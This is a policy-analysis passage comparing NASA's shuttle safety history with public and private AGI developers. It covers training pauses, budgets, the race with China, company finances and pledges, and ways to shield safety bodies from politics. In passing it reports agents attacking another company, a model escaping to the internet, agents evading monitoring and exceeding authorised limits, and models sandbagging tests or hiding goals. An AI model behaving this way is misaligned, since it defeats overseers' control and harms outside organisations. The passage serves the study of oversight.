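Most of the detailed evidence so far comes from NASA, which flew one type of spacecraft in public for thirty years. A public AGI developer would train software that changes every few months, perhaps in secret. These differences make some of NASA's failures less likely to recur and others more dangerous. The comparison with private developers also matters, because they have their own reasons to hurry, and in 2026 some had to choose between speed and caution.

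### Training has no launch day

A shuttle launch happened in public at a set time, so anyone at NASA who wanted to stop one knew when to object. AI developers also launch models, but the danger can start before release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal or misuse a model that only the developer's staff can use, and that a capable enough model could escape or manipulate its overseers before its training ends. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent two incidents at OpenAI in 2026. In July, its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

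Training is easier to stop than a series of launches, though. Missing a launch period would have delayed NASA's Centaur missions by a year, and one late space station flight could hold up all the others. A developer can save a training run and restart it from the same point, so a three-week pause delays the run by about three weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse expects getting permission to take longer than the technical steps.

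Secrecy would also weaken politicians' fear of blame, because a secret project could have a serious failure that no outsider heard about. Challenger, by contrast, broke apart on live television, and within a week President Reagan had set up a commission to investigate. The earlier 91% threshold from Fishman and Klunover's model assumes that voters would certainly notice a disaster. If they noticed only half the time, doing nothing would be half as risky for the incumbent, and the threshold would rise to about 96%.

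### Harm that may be hard to see

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and almost 30 after Columbia, and used the time to redesign the parts that had failed. But people might not get a second chance after losing control of an AI system more capable than they are.

Managers at an AGI developer might also have worse evidence beforehand than NASA's managers had. The soot on a used O-ring was a fair record of what had happened in flight, even if managers misread it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can learn to tell when someone is testing them, so a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities or conceal its goals. A run of clean results could then reassure managers, as a run of undamaged flights did at NASA, but be weaker evidence of safety.

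Some failures of monitoring at private developers are already known. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it might discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it.

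The scale of the possible harm could make sponsors more careful. No president ever flew on the shuttle, but an AI catastrophe could kill the people who paid for the system, along with their families. This would give them a strong personal reason to fund safety work if they believed in the danger. But they might consider the risk acceptable, as the managers who approved Challenger's launch did.

### A design that changes every few months

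Before Challenger, NASA had flown the same basic booster joint 24 times, and its engineers slowly got used to seeing it damaged. A company may replace its main AI model within a year, which leaves staff less time to get used to its faults. They can still get used to faults that carry over when the next model is trained in a similar way. A good safety record is also weaker evidence for AI than it was for NASA, whose 24 flights were some guide to how the next would go, because a model's record may be a poor guide to a successor with new abilities.

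The federal budget process is poorly suited to rapid changes in AI models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a public AGI developer replaced its main model every six months, a safety team that requested funding eighteen months ahead would be planning tests for models three generations away.

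Developers can also make repairs much faster than NASA could. NASA expected to take 27 months to repair the booster joint. After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training within two weeks. A sponsor may be more willing to tolerate a stop of two weeks than one of two years.

But quick fixes may not be good ones. METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hastily correcting a model's bad behaviour can reinforce it, for example by teaching the model to deceive. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

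### A race without a date

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers could count the spare days left before the Node 2 launch. A developer racing China can't tell how much time it has to spare, because nobody outside China's laboratories knows when those laboratories might reach AGI. Any delay could therefore seem too long. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that when safety tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken could lead a government project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

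The Apollo programme is a closer and more encouraging parallel to this race than the shuttle. President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, in open competition with the Soviet Union. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while it redesigned the capsule. It still landed on the Moon in July 1969, so a political deadline can leave room for a long safety stop. But Apollo had a lot of money, with NASA's share of federal spending peaking at over 4% in 1966, and the stop came only after the three deaths.

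The race with China could ease. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Neither measure limits how fast either country can develop AI.

### If AGI came within one presidential term

How much NASA's budget history matters depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasts differ by more than twenty years. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records of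 prediction. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

These forecasts differ in what they predict. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated researcher would need to do only one kind of job. OpenAI's date is also a company goal, and OpenAI benefits when investors believe it. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

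The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, or roughly 5% a year. The table shows what a safety budget would lose at that rate, starting in December 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Presidential elections before then | Share of budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | March 2028 | 0 | 6% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 1 | 26% |
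| Superforecasters' median for AGI | 2047 | 5 | 65% |
| Experts' median for AGI | 2050 | 6 | 70% |

If OpenAI meets its target, slow erosion will hardly have begun, but a deadline could do much more harm in that time. A manager who cut a three-month round of tests to one month would remove two-thirds of the testing in a single decision, about as much as twenty years of erosion would. The Node 2 deadline is therefore the better guide to what might go wrong on a short timeline, while the budget cuts of the 1990s and the changes of administration matter more on the experts' timeline.

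A short timeline would also change what sponsors gain from safety work. If AGI arrived within a president's term, much of the benefit of safety work would come during that term, and so would the blame for an accident. But the president would also want credit for building AGI first, and might push to finish it before leaving office. Which motive was stronger would depend on how likely the president thought an accident was.

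Dangerous abilities could also arrive before AGI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Amodei sells AI, so he may overestimate how fast it will improve, but it would still be unsafe for a developer's safety team to wait until AI meets a definition of AGI before testing for such an ability.

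### What private developers promised

A company doesn't have to win elections, but it can withdraw a safety promise as easily as a president can revoke an order. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's original wording: it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. One critic recalls employees saying that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses was tied when he sailed past the sirens.

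The policy loosened over time. By 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

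The pledge lasted about 29 months before competition ended it. That was roughly twice as long as President Biden's executive order on AI, which ended because of an election. No outside body had to agree to either change.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei made a new promise that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is broad and includes no test for whether Anthropic has broken it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

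### The pressure to earn

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It has also agreed to spend far more than it earns. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Yeni Şafak puts them at $417 billion or more because it leaves out contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned.

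Most of these costs are fixed, but customers pay according to how much they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash and more likely to default. The $69.8 billion comes to about $191 million a day. If Anthropic used nothing it was paying for during an 11-day pause, it would waste about $2.1 billion. A pause in training alone would cost less, since some of the same chips could serve customers.

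A delay could cost more in lost sales than in idle chips. Anthropic's newest models bring in most of its revenue, and Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the leading private ones. A three-month delay would use up most of that lead. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar limits. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

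Anthropic also has protection that NASA never had. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it had to pay on those commitments over the next year, and its listing brought in another $79 billion. Its seven founders share 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so they couldn't force the company to cut its safety spending.

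Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money. Many of its employees own shares too, so the people who decide whether a model is ready may lose money by delaying it, which was not true of civil servants at NASA.

OpenAI is less able to resist because it is still looking for money. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking $30 billion or more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI planned to delay its listing until 2027 to see how investors received Anthropic's.

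### What they did after incidents

Both companies did stop some work in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), describes a two-week pause in training models for release. The company's largest planned training run did not start until 28 August.

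Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again after its research model reached the internet in September. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A month later Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have skipped one version without slowing down much.

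These companies did better than NASA in one respect. They stopped after incidents in which nobody is known to have died, whereas NASA kept flying after it found damaged seals in 1985 and after a large piece of foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank in October 2002. OpenAI also gave up a product launch while it was trying to raise money.

But the pauses were short and came after something had already gone wrong. Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI did, so OpenAI couldn't have dealt with it quietly. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. None of these cases shows what a company would do in the harder case of a model that customers liked but that looked likely to become dangerous later.

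### What American leaders have said about slowing down

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Moran quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time to advance alignment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed that developers needed to pace themselves.

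President Trump took the opposite position, promising at the end of September 2026 never to hold AI back, according to AP's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at that time with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is one page long and has no legal force, according to IANS. It asks each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that the company fixes any problems, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

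CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. This political deadline speeds up safety work, whereas no political deadline did so before either shuttle accident. But four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a frontier AI company, and a company could meet the deadline with an audit that examined very little.

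The administration's opposition to slowing down isn't absolute, since it has held back particular models by restricting exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. But a public AGI developer that wanted to pause for several months would have to persuade a president who had promised not to get in AI's way, whereas OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop in September.

### How public ownership could ease the pressure

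A public AGI developer would have no shareholders, and it wouldn't need to release a new model every few months to pay for its chips. Its staff wouldn't risk losing valuable shares by reporting a problem. If Congress paid for its computing in advance, it could pause without risking default.

Public ownership might also end the race between American companies. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a key advantage of a single government project is that it could set one standard for when to pause, without giving the least careful company an edge. Bostrom argues that a leading developer has less room to test extra safeguards when others are close behind.

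Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and four months ahead of the best Chinese model. The first figure is invented, and the second is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for freely downloadable models. Acting alone, the company can spend one month on extra tests before someone overtakes it, while a single national project could spend four. The project would gain that time only if the government can stop other American companies from competing, and if merging them doesn't slow the work so much that the lead disappears.

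A government can also negotiate a treaty, which a company can't. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would help, the United States would probably need China to slow down as well. A president who controlled the American project could offer to delay it in return for a similar delay in China, and could make that offer credible by stopping the project himself.

### How it could increase the pressure

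Safety decisions would depend on fewer people at a single public AGI developer than across several private ones. When several companies build AI, one of them can pause even if the president objects. If one public project built all of the country's frontier models, a sponsor in a hurry could shorten the tests on every one of them.

A public AGI developer would also need a great deal of public money, which Bostrom raises as an objection to a government project. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months are almost three times NASA's budget for fiscal 2026. A programme of that size would be an obvious target for cuts in every budget negotiation, and its leaders would need frequent successes to defend it, as NASA's leaders did.

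A public AGI developer might have fewer defenders than NASA. Bostrom notes that defence contractors protect themselves by spreading factories across important political districts. AI companies, by contrast, employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for destroying jobs. Members of Congress who fought for a space centre in their state might not do the same for an alignment team.

A national AGI project would remove its domestic competitors but could intensify the race with other countries. Bostrom argues that rival countries would have a stronger reason to build their own AGI if the American project belonged to the government than if they could buy shares in it.

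Outsiders would probably also know less about the risks. Anthropic had to publish 93 pages of risk disclosures to list its shares. Companies write these disclosures partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but a classified project wouldn't publish anything similar. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers over models they say could cause catastrophic harm. Such a case would be harder to win against a federal agency, because American law shields the government from many claims about its policy choices.

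Public development might not remove the profit motive either, since a public developer would probably use contractors. Contractors can give in to pressure from the agencies that hire them, as the Rogers Commission concluded Morton Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. A contractor-run AGI laboratory could face pressure from both the president's deadline and its own shareholders.

The case for public ownership is therefore strongest if American companies hurry mainly because they are competing with each other, and the government can end that competition. It is much weaker if they hurry mainly out of fear of China, because the people running a public project would share that fear, and the government sponsoring it would have to answer for the loss if China won.

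### What a fair comparison would measure

Safety budgets don't show when managers reassign chips, so a better comparison would include the share of computing that goes to safety work, how many planned tests each developer finished, and how often its leaders waived a requirement. It would also include how long each developer paused after a bad result and whether it changed anything before restarting.

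Incident counts could be a misleading way to compare public and private developers, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents will have fewer to report. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after reviewing the agents' past behaviour. Outside evaluators would need to examine both kinds of developer equally closely before anyone could compare their records.

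A public AGI developer should also be compared with all the private developers together, not only the most careful one, because the public faces the combined risk. As an invented example, suppose five companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that each developer's risk is independent of the others. The chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 4.9%. A public developer with a 3% chance would be more dangerous than any one of the companies, but replacing all five with it would lower the total risk. If the companies kept operating alongside it, the total would rise to nearly 8%.

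Finally, researchers should study each kind of developer when it is under the most pressure. For a public developer, that would include the months before an election or budget decision. For a private one, it would include the months before it raises money or lists its shares, or before its staff can sell theirs. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell freely, and the founders and largest holders up to a year. If Anthropic published the dates and length of its test rounds, outsiders could check whether the rounds became shorter as these sale dates approached.

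## What can protect safety work from politics?

Fiscal rules and a free press seem to weaken political budget cycles, but they affect a country's total spending and can't protect one safety team's money, time or staff. Some public bodies are protected more directly by how they get their money, set their requirements or choose their leaders. Each of these arrangements also makes it harder for voters to control the body through elected officials.

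### Money voted ahead of time

The mildest way to protect a safety budget is for Congress to vote on it early. A multi-year appropriation lets an agency spend a sum over several years, while an advance appropriation provides money for a fiscal year at least a year away. Congress has funded most veterans' medical care in advance since fiscal 2011, so veterans' hospitals could keep paying their staff during the 43-day shutdown of 2025. An alignment team with the same arrangement would have its money on 1 October even if Congress hadn't finished the rest of the budget.

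Congress can still take back money it has reserved for later years. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys vaccines and treatments for use after a biological, chemical or nuclear attack. Like AI safety work, the programme prepares for a disaster that might never happen. Drug companies needed to believe that the government would still be buying years later, but over the decade Congress diverted a substantial part of the money to other health programmes.

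Since the 1970s, Congress had funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to keep politicians from influencing its programmes. But in July 2025 Congress rescinded $1.1 billion, two years of funding, and the corporation began to close within weeks.

Advance funding helps when Congress passes a budget late, but it can't stop a majority from ending the programme. It weakens accountability only slightly, although a team that has wasted two years' money may already be due a third year's.

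### Agencies with their own income

The Tennessee Valley Authority has paid for its power business by selling electricity and bonds since 1959, so a late budget can't stop it. But it still depends on the president for its board. After President Trump removed some of its directors in 2025, the board had too few members to take formal votes for nearly a year. T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* reports that the Senate confirmed four of Trump's nominees that December. In February 2026 the new board voted to keep the authority's two largest coal plants open, although the authority had promised to start closing them in 2027, according to WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). The board also removed renewable energy from the authority's strategic plan. A president could change a self-financing AGI developer's priorities in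 the same way without affecting its income.

Self-financing would also expose a developer to the commercial pressure that public ownership is supposed to remove, because the developer would need to keep releasing models to earn fees from customers. Fees would suit a separate safety body better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, though Congress still sets the total each year.

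Congress tried a different source of money for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created after the 2008 financial crisis. Each quarter the bureau's director determines how much it needs, up to a yearly cap, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount. According to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025), the cap was originally $598 million, or 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, and rose with an index of pay to $823 million by fiscal 2025.

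In July 2025 Congress cut the percentage in the bureau's funding formula from 12% to 6.5%, which lowered that year's cap to about $446 million. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had wanted 0%, but the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly advised that this broke the rules for budget bills that need only a simple majority. The formula had protected the bureau from yearly bargaining, but it didn't prevent Congress from nearly halving the cap in one bill.

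The executive branch then tried to cut off the money without Congress. By law, the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department decided that this meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was losing money by that measure, so the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, declined to request any transfers.

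A judge rejected this interpretation in December, and in January Vought requested $145 million. The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026) relays a report that the request was a little more than half of what the bureau used to need each quarter, and that its bank examinations had stopped. By September 2026, three district judges had ruled against the Justice Department's interpretation, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. The third judge found that Vought had violated the separation of powers, but ordered no funding for fiscal 2026 because the year was almost over.

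The bureau's money bypassed Congress, but an official chosen by the president still had to request it. A safety fund would be harder to block if the law fixed the amount and required the Treasury to pay it automatically, but a wasteful fund would also be harder to correct. The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, but critics had long objected that it escaped Congress's control of spending. Because opponents couldn't bargain over the bureau's budget each year, they had more reason to attack the funding formula.

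### Contributions under a treaty

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gets most of its money from its member states under a convention signed in 1953. Each country's share depends mainly on its national income, and a council of all the members approves the budget. A government that wants to pay less must persuade the others or leave, and leaving takes at least a year.

The United States used yearly appropriations to fund a larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. A year later CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008. CERN's treaty was one difference between the projects, but the American machine's estimated cost had also more than doubled, and CERN already had a tunnel. CERN's council also cut members' contributions by roughly 8% in 1996, when Germany was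 still paying for reunification and pushed for savings.

A treaty might protect an AGI developer's safety budget less well in the United States, because Congress would still have to appropriate the American share. For fiscal 2008, the White House requested $160 million for ITER, an international fusion project, and Congress provided about $11 million. Partner governments would also want access to the models in return for their money. If voters in one country thought the project had become dangerous, their government would have only one vote on the council.

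### A fixed share for safety

A developer could also reserve part of its resources for safety. As a precedent, the leaders of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health set aside about 3% of its budget to study its ethical, legal and social effects, and in 1993 Congress required at least 5%. The money paid for a great deal of research, but the researchers had no authority over the project.

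OpenAI made a similar promise about computing power. In July 2023 it pledged to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team studying how to control AI more capable than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge because it had not published its total computing power or a timetable.

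A public AGI developer could better protect safety work by logging each chip's use and giving the logs to an outside auditor. The auditor would also have to decide what counted as safety work. Otherwise, a manager who had to spend 20% on safety could count training that made a model follow customers' instructions, which the developer would have done anyway. Federal preparedness spending had a similar problem when firefighting grants raised the total while other protective work shrank.

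Any fixed percentage is somewhat arbitrary. It may be too high in a quiet year and much too low after an alarming test, so a minimum makes more sense than an exact share. But even a generous minimum protects only the resources for safety work, and managers can still ignore the results when a deadline is close.

### Engineers who own the requirements

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving some decisions from the people responsible for the schedule to an independent technical authority, a body outside the programme's budget and schedule. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The authority would set technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, engineers with no responsibility for the Node 2 date would have classified the foam loss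 of October 2002.

Waivers had become routine at NASA. The shuttle had 4,222 items in its most critical categories, and 3,233 of them, about 77%, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The Board's main models came from the US Navy. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the fleet's nuclear reactors from design to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to include two presidential elections. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for its weaknesses themselves. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

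The Navy started SUBSAFE, its programme to prevent flooding in submarines, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It limited how deep existing submarines could go until they had passed a new inspection. SUBSAFE divides responsibility between a programme manager, a technical authority that owns the requirements, and a separate organisation that checks compliance. The manager can't relax a requirement unless the other two agree. No certified submarine has sunk. Scorpion, which the Navy lost in 1968, had not completed its certification.

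The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for Air Force launches with these checks, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups of launches probably differed in other ways, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

An AGI developer would find the Navy's approach harder to follow. Reactor designs change slowly and the Navy can write down what a safe reactor must do, but nobody can yet write a complete set of requirements for an AI system more capable than its makers. The approach also gives a lot of power to people who are hard to replace. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors, ran it for more than thirty years and was notoriously hard to overrule.

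### How independent NASA's safety staff became

The Rogers Commission had asked for something similar in 1986, a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office that July, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office's head never received direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. GAO pointed this out in 1990, and NASA had not fixed it by 2003.

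In 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and analysis. By 2005 the agency had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and in 2006 it shared that role among engineering and safety officials who did not report to programme managers.

In June 2006, these officials recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because pieces of foam could still break off its fuel tank. They were Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, its head of safety, who had resigned from the shuttle programme ten years earlier over its structure. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would put more pressure on the flights left before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010.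 O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could wait on the station. Discovery returned safely.

Unlike Thiokol's objection before Challenger, this one reached the top of the agency, and Griffin gave his reasons publicly. But NASA's safety officials could not stop the launch, and the schedule was still one of the reasons for going ahead.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights in a row. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was still worried about these engineers' independence in 2026.

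### Stopping rules for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised AGI project:

- rules for reporting dangers quickly, with protected ways for staff to dissent
- thresholds and procedures for pausing
- a safety board with binding authority
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk
- a division that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises
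- a project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research, with plans for using it on safety

The pause rules are the most direct protection against a deadline. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. In a serious case, the safety board would decide whether training could resume.

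This makes it much easier to stop than to restart. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could take advantage of that. One alternative is to let staff request a quick review, but if a dangerous model could escape within minutes, a review might take too long.

The dissent channel would follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would have to try to settle the dispute. Someone else could represent the objector, who would remain anonymous and could appeal. This might have helped Roger Boisjoly, whose objections to the Challenger launch never reached the officials who approved it. But NASA had an anonymous reporting system before Columbia, and it was still hard for dissenting views to reach senior managers. For the channel to work, staff would have to believe that someone will act on their reports.

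The board would consist of technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power to approve or refuse each stage of a model's development. Potentially irreversible decisions would need a supermajority. Choosing the experts would be difficult, because specialists disagree widely about the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president could find a respected researcher who thought most of the tests were unnecessary.

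A few unelected experts could then block a project that voters wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit them to technical safety and leave strategy to the government, but accepts that the two overlap. The board's members would also need secure jobs, and American law now protects such jobs much less than it did.

### Job protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years, American law allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing the heads of some agencies without a good reason. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, saying only that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now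 dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without a good reason.

Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts writing that officials who use the president's power must be removable, so that they answer to the president and the president answers to the people. This is a serious objection to any independent safety board, because voters could not remove its members if they wrongly blocked or approved a project.

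National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that a narrow exemption may remain for a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". A panel that only tested the government's models and published the results might qualify, but a board that could halt a federal project probably would not. No court has considered either case. The Supreme Court did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss officials appointed by an agency's head, or what the ruling means for career civil servants.

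Fixed terms still affect when a president can fill a post, but they may no longer stop a president from removing the person who holds it. Ten days after the ruling, Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, and its one remaining Republican resigned. A White House official cited the Slaughter decision, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. Votebeat's *Trump fires all Election Assistance Commission members, leaving agency unable to act* (2026) explains that it is unresolved whether a commission that must be balanced between the parties deserves an exception.

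The commission can't take official action until it has new members, and Trump can't appoint them without the Senate. For an AGI developer, the effect of emptying a safety board would depend on the powers Congress had given the board. Dismissing its members would let the developer continue if it could act unless the board objected, but would stop the developer if it needed the board's approval. The Congressional Research Service lists minimum attendance and supermajority votes among the tools Congress still has, so Congress could probably require the board's approval.

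Courts can also protect ordinary staff, at least for a time. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that judges blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a narrower outcome. It says the appeals court declined to approve layoffs of about half the remaining staff and sent the plan to another judge. Either way, employees spent more than a year unsure whether they would keep their jobs, and a safety researcher with other offers might leave before the case is settled.

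Other countries can protect safety work from politics more strongly than the United States can. In Britain, ministers need the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts. Parliament could give an AI safety body the same protection.

### What central banks show

Central banks are the best-known case of politicians giving up a power that could help them win elections. An independent central bank can refuse to create the pre-election boom in Nordhaus's theory. Rogoff argued in 1985 that a country can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little in a recession. An AI safety board could similarly be too cautious, for example by holding back a model that people urgently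 needed to defend against a cyberattack.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without noticeably worse growth or unemployment. This doesn't prove that independence caused the low inflation. In *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993), Adam Posen argued that independence and low inflation both came from a financial industry that opposed inflation and was politically strong enough to get its way.

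If Posen is right, an independent safety board would need powerful supporters of its own. Banks and bondholders complain quickly about inflation because they lose money soon after it rises, but most of the people who would benefit from alignment research don't know it exists.

Safety is also harder than inflation to hand over to experts. Statistics offices publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can compare them with the target, but no such index exists for the chance of losing control of a model. A central bank can set interest rates by itself and reverse a mistake at its next meeting, but a safety board would depend on the developer for chips, staff and access to models, and might not get a chance to correct a wrong approval.

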